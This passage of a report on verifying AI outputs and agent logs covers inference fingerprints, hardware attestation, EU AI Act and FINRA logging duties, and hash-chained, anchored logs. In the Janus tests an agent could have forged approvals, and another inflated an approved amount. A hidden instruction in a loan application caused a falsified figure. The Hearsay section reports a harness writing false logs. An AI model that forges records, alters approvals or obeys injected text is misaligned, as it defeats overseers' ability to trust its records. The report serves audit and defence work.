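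When Ong and colleagues tested the method on changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, it gave no false positives or false negatives. At most 28 of the 128 values differed in scale between honest runs, below the acceptance limit of 38, while a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. Making the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token. They warn that finer changes, such as a slight rewording of the prompt, are much harder to detect.

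*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out a more basic gap in TOPLOC. The fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Someone could type "no other debts", run the sentence through the genuine model and get a valid fingerprint.

The Token-DiFR method checks the choice of each token. At temperatures above zero, the software draws random numbers to choose tokens, and a starting value called the seed determines those numbers. A verifier who knows the seed and has the model can work out which token should have come next. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, and mismatches usually occur where two tokens were nearly tied. The method scores the provider by how far its tokens fall short of the expected ones, averaged over many tokens. The provider doesn't have to compute anything extra.

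The table gives the AUROC for three deviations in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The KV cache, mentioned in the second row, holds the model's intermediate results for earlier text.

| Deviation | 30 tokens | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
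| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The loan summary, at 70 tokens, is too short for a confident verdict on anything but a gross substitution. The method is better suited to auditing a service than to settling a dispute over one answer. For single answers, Karvonen and colleagues offer a second method that, like TOPLOC, compares activations. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC, but neither method can verify who chose the words.

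At temperature zero, Token-DiFR needs no seed, so an outsider can use it without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. The outputs from Groq and Silicon Flow were close to what they advertised. The other three diverged more, though for Cerebras and DeepInfra much of the gap probably came from an older prompt format rather than a worse model. A dishonest provider could also pass this check by behaving honestly only at temperature zero.

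*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that relied on strangers' computers and used TOPLOC to detect cheating. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the verifier can process all the answer's tokens at once.

None of this helps a customer of Claude, because the verifier needs the weights and Anthropic doesn't release them. A zero-knowledge proof might get around this, since it shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Such proofs used to be too slow to be practical. By the figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite for zkLLM, a 2024 system, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days of computing.

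*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work of producing a proof by covering only a random sample of the calculation. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights and hidden prompts, and later proves that an answer is consistent with it. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took about 450 seconds on one GPU. Customers can check proofs of this kind in about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass, but Song argues that the common ways of cheating, such as substituting a cheaper model, affect far more than half. The system is still at the research stage, and 450 seconds is slow for a model much smaller than any the bank would use.

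### Statements signed by the hardware

Hardware attestation is already on sale in 2026. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer compares the measurement with the expected value. The measurement can identify a model only if it covers the model's weights or a program that checks them.

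According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. Attestation alone therefore isn't evidence about any particular answer. *Don't Trust, Verify* describes a service from the cloud company io.net in which the protected machine signs each response and the customer checks that the signing address matches the one in the attestation. With such a signature, the bank could show that a machine running known software produced the words "no other debts". The bank would have to store the text, signature and attestation itself, because io.net keeps no conversations.

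Such evidence has no standard format yet. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed receipt that ties the model's identity and hashes of the input and output to the attestation, but the proposal is an early draft.

The slowdown can be small. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs with well-configured software, and 30–40% with standard software in its usual configuration. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and did not test security or measure how long attestation takes. Older chips also protect less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100, which Azure and Google Cloud already offered with this protection, left the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted.

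Attestation has no error rate comparable to those of TOPLOC and DiFR, because a signature is either valid or invalid. The risk is that the hardware is flawed or the approved software has a back door. *Is private inference real yet?* reviewed commercial services in May 2026 and put most of them at its lowest stage. In one of the redpill service's deployments, the measured start-up script gave the operator remote access, which no check on the customer's side could prevent. The review placed another service, tinfoil, one stage higher.

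Larger companies sell attestation too. Cohere, which develops its own models, offers a version of its hosting service that attests both the main processor and the GPU. But customers can't get this for every model. Song notes that the approach requires particular GPUs and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. In 2025, Anthropic served Claude on TPUs, Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs.

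For closed models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines protected hardware with recomputation. The provider records activations at the boundaries between blocks of the model, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside a trusted execution environment. This could also reveal some faults that attestation would miss. Approved software with a compiler bug like Anthropic's would pass attestation, but recomputation on a correctly working system can expose the bug. With enough output, Karvonen and colleagues detected simulated faults that disturbed only 1% of token choices.

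## What the EU AI Act and US brokerage guidance ask firms to log

From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require banks to keep logs of AI systems that assess borrowers. It won't require them to sign those logs or store a confidence score for each statement. In the United States, non-binding guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, suggests keeping more specific records, including prompts, outputs and model versions. The auditor in the loan case may therefore find that the bank kept too little to explain the summary but broke no logging rule in the AI Act.

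### The bank's duties under the AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as evaluating a person's creditworthiness. The loan assistant is a borderline case because it only summarises files for an officer who makes the decision. Article 6 exempts some systems that prepare for a human assessment, but never those that profile people. Summarising someone's income and debts may well count as profiling, so the bank would be wise to treat the assistant as high-risk.

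The Act divides the duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. If the bank bought the assistant, the seller is the provider. If the bank built it on a model rented through Bedrock, the bank is probably both provider and deployer, so it has all the duties in the table.

| Article | Who | Duty |
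|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Explain in the instructions, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and state the level and the measures used in the instructions |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
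| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for the logs. They should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a "substantial modification", help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

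A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the law or alters its purpose. Replacing the model behind the loan assistant could be such a change, which is a good reason to log the model identifier, although Article 12 does not mention one.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera images. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit assessment, so it does not expressly require the bank to store the prompt or the words "no other debts".

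The wording also leaves some doubt about who has to switch logging on. Article 12 requires only that a system "technically allow" automatic recording, and a system with logging available but turned off arguably meets that requirement. A deployer that left logging off would struggle to monitor the system as Article 26 requires. However, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a financial institution counts as meeting this monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. For a bank, those rules may therefore matter more than the AI Act in deciding how closely to monitor the assistant.

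### Later start dates

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

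The Omnibus removed machinery from the full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements, including the Article 19 duty to keep logs, into the machinery rules, with a target date of 2 August 2028.

The bank's assistant wrote the disputed summary in November 2025, long before any of these dates, so any records the auditor finds in the log are there because other laws required them or the bank chose to keep them.

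### Keeping logs for six months or longer

Articles 19 and 26 require firms to keep logs for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which for 25-year loans should be much longer. In the loan case, the borrower stopped paying a year after the decision, so a bank that deleted its logs after six months would have no record of the summary. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so the retention period may well come from that law.

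The duty covers only logs under the firm's control. Bedrock's invocation logs qualify because Amazon delivers them to the bank's storage. Records that a model company keeps for itself, such as how it routed a request, would normally be outside the bank's control, so the bank can't rely on Article 26 to preserve them.

Data protection law limits how long a bank can keep the log, because it contains the applicant's salary and debts. Article 26 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The blog datenschutz notizen calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A bank that wants to keep full prompts for years needs a better reason than the AI Act's minimum, such as having to answer complaints during the life of the loan.

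### Does Article 12 require tamper-evident logs?

Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against tampering, but companies that sell logging software often link it to cryptography. For example, TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures as the company's way of meeting the article's requirements, which could easily lead a buyer to think the law demands them.

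The Act does require signatures on one kind of log. The logging guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), notes that the technical documentation must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. These signatures show who takes responsibility for the tests, but they don't protect the records the assistant produces later, when officers use it.

Vendors have a somewhat better argument under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article concerns the system rather than its records and prescribes no particular technique, but one could argue that it should extend to an intruder who edits the logs. Even on that reading, it would be of little help against an employee who is authorised to change them.

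The stronger case for protecting logs is that they may be used as evidence. A bank monitoring its own assistant usually wants accurate logs, because a false log would hide faults it needs to fix. In a dispute, however, the bank might gain by changing "no other debts" to "one car loan, €9,000" and blaming the officer for ignoring the warning. If the log is unprotected, the officer's lawyer can point out that the bank could have changed it, and the bank will find it hard to prove that it didn't.

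*prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working. The reconstruction should be good enough for an authority to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An authority, too, would struggle to verify this if the firm under investigation could have rewritten the logs without leaving a trace.

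Tamper-evident logs are therefore a sensible way to serve the aim of Article 12, although the article does not mention them. If the bank buys them, it should ask who will hold the signing key.

### Two unfinished standards

Standards could eventually make the duty more precise. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Two draft standards deal with logging, and neither was finished by mid-2026.

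The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on logging for AI systems in general. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international draft had just reached its final-draft stage. The listings for the two European versions give expected publication dates of 30 May and 14 June 2027. If those dates hold, banks will have about six months to adapt before the Annex III duties begin.

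CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the November 2025 draft of the international standard, requires an organisation to identify what protection its logs need for integrity and confidentiality. But it lists checks for data tampering only among the things that logging "can include". Standards use "shall" for requirements and "can" for possibilities, so a firm could conclude that its logs need no hash chain and still follow this part of the text.

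Some less prominent provisions could be more useful to the auditor. The technical documentation must state, where applicable, how the system handles failures, and the draft gives the example of a log that runs out of memory. The system might then stop, overwrite its oldest records or carry on without logging, and the auditor would need to know which before drawing conclusions from a missing entry.

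The European draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can establish. It also has a clause on log protection and links how long logs are kept to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. It is debatable whether this would apply to a bad loan, although the draft's definition of harm includes economic interference with fundamental rights.

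### What Spain's supervisor advises

AESIA developed its guide in a Spanish pilot programme for testing AI regulation and published it on 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus. The guide is not binding, but it gives a bank much more detailed guidance than Article 12 does.

AESIA advises firms to decide first which risks they need to monitor, then design records for those risks and name the people in charge of them. Its list of common fields includes a unique identifier, the user, the time, the input and its source, the output, and the model with its version and settings. In the loan case, these fields would give the auditor most of what a good Bedrock record contains, and the source field might also show which file the text came from.

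The guide says records should be authentic and free of unauthorised changes, but it recommends ordinary security rather than hashes or digital signatures. It says firms should control access, use backup servers, and record who opened the logs, when and from where. They can also give staff a separate copy so that nobody needs to touch the original. In one example, an independent professional who neither develops nor administers the AI system captures the records. This would make it harder for the developers to hide a mistake, although the professional would still rely on whatever the system sends.

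The guide also forbids deleting records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises it. The bank therefore has to stop routine deletion of the disputed loan's records as soon as proceedings begin.

AESIA's examples show how much the useful contents of a log depend on the task. The log for a system that gives insulin includes the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose, so a reviewer can see what happened next. A bank could similarly record whether an officer later corrected the assistant's loan summary. Without that record, the log contains the assistant's statements but no evidence of whether they were correct.

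### FINRA's suggestions for brokers

FINRA published its *2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* in December 2025. FINRA has no authority over a European bank's lending, but its suggestions are closer to what the auditor needs than the wording of Article 12. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the report is much more specific about monitoring than the previous year's. FINRA's suggested practices include reviewing prompts and responses over time, storing prompt and output logs, and tracking which model version a firm used and when.

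Goodwin (2026) also lists formal approval of new uses, testing for accuracy and reliability, and human validation. FINRA observed members using generative AI for summarisation, among other uses, so the advice would be directly relevant to a US broker with a tool like the loan assistant.

Much of the commentary on FINRA's report has overstated its legal force. Archive Intel traces the claim that brokers must now keep their prompts to one sentence on page 27, which lists prompt and output logs among practices that a firm "may want to consider". The company concludes that this is advice about managing AI tools, not a record-keeping requirement. Archive Intel sells archiving services and would benefit from such a requirement, which makes its reading more credible. FINRA describes the report as a resource to help firms strengthen their compliance programmes.

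Binding record-keeping requirements come from other rules, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. Brokers who keep them electronically must use either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system that keeps an audit trail of changes. An email to a client falls under the rule whether a person or a model drafted it. FINRA suggests logging the prompt as well, but that suggestion alone does not make the prompt a client communication.

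The US rule on brokers' records requires protection against alteration, but Article 12 of the EU AI Act has no such requirement for logs.

### Accuracy of the system and confidence in a claim

Neither the AI Act nor FINRA's report calls for a confidence score for each claim. Article 15 of the Act requires accuracy of the system as a whole. In the instructions, the provider must state the level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, under Article 13, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

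Suppose the provider tests the loan assistant on 1,000 files. The assistant makes 4,000 statements, of which 120 are wrong, so the provider could state an accuracy of 97%. If each wrong statement is in a different summary, 120 of the 1,000 summaries contain an error, and the provider could equally state that 88% of summaries are fully correct. Article 15 does not prescribe which figure to use.

Either figure could help the bank decide whether to buy the assistant, but neither would have helped the officer find the false statement about debts. Applying an accuracy of 97% to individual claims would give each one the same score of 0.97, so the officer couldn't use the scores to tell which claims were more likely to be false.

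Article 13 also requires the instructions to include, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the system's output. A provider could meet this duty partly with confidence scores, but the article does not require them. The closest AESIA's guide comes to requiring them is an example about a system that records employees' attendance by face recognition, where the suggested log includes the confidence level of each identification. A single score works there because each identification is one claim about who someone is, whereas the loan summary contains four claims.

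FINRA suggests that people validate outputs. If reviewers mark each statement as correct or incorrect, instead of approving or rejecting whole summaries, their marks could help the bank test confidence scores for single claims.

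## How agent logs are hashed, signed and timestamped

A bank can build a tamper-evident log from well-established parts. The bank's software writes each record in a fixed format and hashes it together with the previous hash. It then groups the records under a Merkle root, signs the root and has an outside party timestamp or publish it.

Two designs from 2026 apply these steps to AI agents. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each tool call against a signed list of permissions and logs the decision. The program is still being built and has no test results. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working prototype that stores each action with its context, such as who approved it and which documents the agent had read.

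### From one record to a published hash

Suppose the loan assistant is an agent that reads the file, writes the summary and sends it to the officer. Before hashing each record, the software has to fix its exact bytes. In JSON, a common text format, the software could write the applicant's income before or after the debts. Both versions mean the same thing but have different hashes, so an auditor could mistake a harmless reordering for tampering. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by using deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers.

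Its records cover the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the documents and environment involved, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid customers from logging it.

A Mandato record contains the time, the tool call, the permission that applied, the decision and the result of each rule behind it. The decision is to permit the call, deny it or pass it to a person. Racioppi's formula links the records:

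$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i^{-h})$$

*H* is the hash function, and *h* with the index *i* is the hash of record *i*. The double bar joins two pieces of data, and the last term is record *i* without its own hash.

The effect is easy to check by hand with a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from zero. In the table, someone at the bank later changes the recorded debts from €0 to €9,000 to make it look as if the officer ignored a warning.

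| Record | Number in the record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the file | 40 pages | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Agent reports the debts | €0, changed to €9,000 | 243 | 270 |
| 3. Officer opens the summary | Staff number 17 | 571 | 411 |

If the forger changes only the debts, record 2 fails the check, because its stored hash is 243 and the auditor calculates 270. If the forger also replaces 243 with 270, record 3 fails instead. Replacing its hash with 411 makes the chain consistent again, and then only someone who kept the original 571 can detect the change. The toy hash would be useless in practice because a debt of €997 gives the same hash as no debt. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

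The next step is to group the records. Agent Flight Recorder builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 or so, which it calls an epoch. It then hashes the tree's root *M* together with the previous epoch's result:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next one no longer matches the epoch before it. Mandato also computes Merkle roots over batches of records. Signing one root per batch takes much less work than signing every record.

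The two designs differ most in the last step. Mandato seals each root with the organisation's signature and sends it to a timestamp authority. Racioppi eventually wants to use "qualified" timestamps, which come from providers approved under EU law. Under that law, data with such a timestamp are presumed intact unless someone disputing them shows otherwise. Agent Flight Recorder publishes each epoch's result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

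### Speed, storage and detected tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the parts of their recorder one at a time and ran each version on 10,000 simulated agent actions. They then edited, deleted and reordered records at ten positions in the log. They also tested forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people.

| Version | Median time per record | Storage per record | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
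|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed fields in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain publication | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system took about 27 microseconds longer per record than plain JSON and used 88% more storage. Neither matters much for an agent whose model calls take seconds. The slowest 1% of records took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder prepared and signed a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch. On 38 actions from real coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds over plain JSON.

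The hash chain missed only changes to the last record, because no later record contains that record's hash. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports the same weakness. A hash chain alone detected 88.2% of 2,000 random deletions, and the ones it missed were all deletions of the final record. Detection rose to 100% when the system also periodically attested the chain's latest hash.

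These percentages depend more on how the tests were set up than on how hash chains work. If 11.8% of random deletions hit the last record, the test logs must have averaged about eight or nine records. In a log of a million records, a random deletion would almost never hit the last one. But someone hiding a mistake doesn't choose at random, and can remove the record that shows it and everything after it.

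The 100% rates also depend on the auditor having evidence that the intruder could not change. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether the end of a log is missing after a break-in requires copies stored on another machine.

Separate fields also made the log easier to search. In one invented incident, a text search for a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the corresponding field returned only the right record.

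Racioppi has so far published only targets for Mandato. For 95% of automatic decisions, the delay should be at most 5% of a typical tool call's duration. Every call that reaches a tool should also have a log record, even if parts of the system crash.

Checking a large log is fast too. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) reports verifying 100 million records in 254.5 seconds on a laptop. The log took up 46 GiB, and each signature covered a segment of about 34,000 records. Janus is designed to store a decision before the agent acts on it, so that a crash cannot leave an action without a record. At light load, the whole check added a median of 5.39 milliseconds per step. Over 72 hours, Arslan killed the log-writing program 81,033 times and found no damage to the log's integrity.

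### Who holds the signing key

A signature identifies the key that made it, so its value depends on who can use that key. A bank that holds the key can still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. Having the company that sold the assistant hold the key instead prevents the bank from doing this alone, but the seller could then do it and may have its own reasons to hide a fault. A thief who copies the key can also forge records in the holder's name.

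Arslan states that Janus cannot detect a consistent false history written by someone with the key. Janus can also miss records cut from the end of an exported log if the log's segment list is unsigned. An auditor can avoid this by requiring a signed list or getting the latest hash from another source.

Giving each participant its own signing key helps only if no other participant can use it. In a Janus test, all 186 answers and results had valid signatures from the right participants, including the separate program that checked loan amounts. But the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, had access to the checking program's key, so the agent could have forged an approval with a valid signature from that program. Arslan later changed the setup so that each container had only its own participant's keys.

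Janus also let through errors that did not involve a forged signature. In one test, a person approved an amount of 100, the agent changed the request to 1,000,000, and Janus counted the approval for the new amount. The audit checked decisions one at a time and accepted them all because each record was correctly formed. Arslan fixed this by tying each approval to the exact proposal, then had to block five ways to bypass the fix.

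Arslan found another failure when testing Janus on 50 invented loan applications. An instruction hidden in one of them led the model to record a request for €40,000 as €4,000. When Arslan replaced the model that recommends approval with a program that approves everything, Janus paid out the €4,000. Janus had checked the recorded amount against the lending limit, but it cannot check that amount against the application. The bank's auditor would have the same problem checking "no other debts".

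### Anchors and witnesses

The remedy for a dishonest key holder is to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person cannot change it. Such a copy, held or published by an outside party, is called an anchor. In the toy example, a regulator who received 571 on the day of the loan decision could later reject a chain that ends in 411. A witness is an outside party that also signs the latest hash, ideally after checking that the log still contains all its earlier entries.

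Storing log records in a Merkle tree reduces the computation needed to check that none have been changed or removed. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) recommends consistency proofs, which are short sets of hashes showing that a later tree extends an earlier one without altering it. The paper presents these proofs as evidence that a log is complete, but they cover only records that were added to the tree. It also recommends anchoring the tree's root hash with an independent system, because whoever runs the log could rebuild the whole tree with altered records.

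Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the main places to put the hash:

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The log's operator | The operator |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key |
| Transparency log, an append-only log run as a service | The service's operator | Anyone with a proof from the log |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Anyone with its certificate |
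| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation | Anyone with the record and its proof |

Anchoring 100,000 records in groups of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If an agent produces one record a second, the operator has up to 100 seconds to rewrite the newest records before publishing their hash. Groups of ten shorten this to ten seconds but raise the estimated cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. An operator can also delay publication, so someone has to watch for late anchors.

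Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without first agreeing on a trusted intermediary. This is somewhat overstated, because the auditor still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the log. Otherwise the bank could anchor two versions from different accounts and later produce the more convenient one. Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be simpler and cheaper when the parties already agree on an auditor. A bank and its regulator can choose a timestamp authority together, so they have little need for a blockchain.

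Anchoring doesn't help with an action that the recorder never received. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Mandato tries to provide it by making tool servers accept connections only from its own program, so an agent can't bypass the log. But Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could suppress a record before the next anchor. Anchoring more often would reduce this risk, as would having a second party sign along with the operator.

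### Erasing personal data from a chained log

A bank may have to delete an applicant's salary and debts from its log while keeping the rest verifiable. If the hash chain covers the full text, deleting one summary makes its record impossible to check. The usual solution is to store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, so the bank can delete the text without changing any record.

A plain hash of a salary gives little privacy, because anyone can hash every plausible salary and compare the results. Mandato uses commitments for sensitive values. A typical commitment hashes the value together with a long random number. To reveal the salary to an auditor, the bank hands over both the salary and the random number. To erase it, the bank deletes both, and nobody can then work out the salary by guessing.

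Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each record's content under a separate key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the other 997 records. But the system derives each record's key from a key for its epoch, so a record's key can be recreated after it is deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator has to destroy or replace the epoch's key material as well. Their formula derives the epoch's key from a master secret, so anyone who keeps that secret can recreate the epoch's key too. The bank would have to plan for this before it wrote the first record, especially if it wanted to erase one applicant's records and keep the others in the same epoch.

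They do not claim that destroying keys satisfies EU data protection law. The remaining record still includes the time and the tool's name, which might identify the applicant when combined with other data. Janus also erases a person's data by destroying a key, but Arslan has not yet built a way to dispose of records whose retention period has ended.

Deleting whole records limits what an auditor can verify. Suppose the bank deletes everything from 2025 and keeps its records from 2026. The first remaining record depends on the hash of a deleted one, so the auditor can check the chain only from there. Tallam suggests keeping the Merkle roots and the proofs for deleted records, or openly accepting a date before which verification is impossible. With the 2025 proofs, an officer who had saved a copy of the record containing the loan summary could still show that the record had been in the log.

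### Protection already in use

Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code, and its blockchain trials ran on a test network. Janus is open source, but Arslan says nobody else has deployed it. A bank that needs to protect its logs today therefore has to rely on older services. Arslan notes that EU rules on IT risk in finance already call for firms to protect their logs against tampering and deletion.

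AWS CloudTrail records actions in a customer's AWS account and can produce signed digest files. In 2025, AWS issued a digest every hour with the hashes of the log files it had delivered in that hour. Each digest also contained the previous one's signature, which made a missing file or digest detectable. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the scheme requires trust in AWS and fails if AWS is a party to the dispute. The scheme suits the auditor in the loan case because AWS holds the signing key and has no stake in the loan.

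The digests cover only CloudTrail's own files, which do not contain prompts or answers. The bank has to hash, sign and timestamp its Bedrock invocation logs itself.

Files in write-once storage cannot be changed or deleted until a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in such storage sufficient for internal audits. Some services offer a looser setting that lets chosen administrators remove the lock, so the auditor should ask which setting the bank used. The lock also makes it harder to erase an applicant's data early, so a bank that may have to do this should encrypt the data first and keep the key elsewhere.

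Some model providers sign parts of their output for their own purposes. In 2025, Anthropic attached a signature to Claude's reasoning so that its servers could recognise the text when a customer's software sent it back. Customers had no public key to check the signature, so it would not help an auditor. Customers can, however, verify signatures from the attested services described earlier.

C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, is for published content. It attaches a signed record of who produced a file, such as an image or video, and which tools changed it. A bank could use it for a published video made with AI, but it would not cover an internal loan summary or the steps that led to it.

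### SCITT and the drafts on AI records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a standard design for transparency logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, RFC 9943, June 2026) sets out the design.

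Under SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. If the signature is valid and the statement meets the service's admission rules, the service adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can verify the receipt offline. The issuer can register the same statement with several services to reduce its dependence on any one of them.

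The bank could sign the Merkle root of each day's log and register it this way. The service would never see the applicants' data, because SCITT allows statements about a hash instead of the full content. If the bank later rewrote a record, the new root would not match the receipt. But the bank could still register a false log. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", though it holds them accountable. They wrote the standard with software supply chains in mind and say it also applies to other kinds of statement.

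According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a status list from 23 November 2026, RFC 9943 is the working group's only published standard. A second document, which defines how software communicates with a transparency service, was awaiting final editing. A third, on one format for receipts, was due for a decision on 17 December.

The same list contains 39 related drafts from individuals, and about half mention AI or agents in their titles. They propose formats for agents' actions, permissions, refusals and reasoning, among other things. One draft, on payments by agents, now contains only a notice that its author has stopped work. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. If a vendor says its product "follows an IETF draft", that draft may therefore be one person's proposal.

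Kamimura's framework is also an individual draft and expires on 22 January 2027. It lists tamper-evident storage as a requirement of Article 12 of the AI Act, but the article does not mention such storage. It also gives the old start date of 2 August 2026.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is the draft closest to a general format for agent logs. It defines common fields for messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning, so one program could read records from different companies' agents. The first version recommended a signed envelope, a hash of the content, write-once storage and retention for at least 12 months. It expired on 29 August 2026, and Birkholz and colleagues issued a second version two days later.

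According to slides for an IETF meeting, no IETF standard yet exists for such records across vendors. The slides also include a promise of cryptographic proof that the recorded behaviour is the actual behaviour, but a signature cannot prove that. Until the IETF adopts a common format, a bank that buys agents from two vendors may need different software to check each agent's log. The bank should keep that software, the public keys and a description of each format for as long as it keeps the records.

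## An experiment on whether outsiders can check an agent's log

*Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, concludes that an outsider can check an agent's log only by comparing it with an account of the same run that the harness did not write. Dai and colleagues tested three safeguards: the harness's own hash chain, a careful reading of the log, and comparison with an account kept by a second writer outside the harness. When they made a harness write false logs, its hash chain exposed none of them. Readers missed many altered logs, but comparison with the second account exposed nearly all of them.

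### Sixteen frameworks without an outside record

Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They left out Claude Code because its source is not public. None of the sixteen kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept append-only logs, and one of these also computed a checksum over its log, but none of the three gave an outsider anything independent to compare the logs with. The other thirteen had no append-only log.

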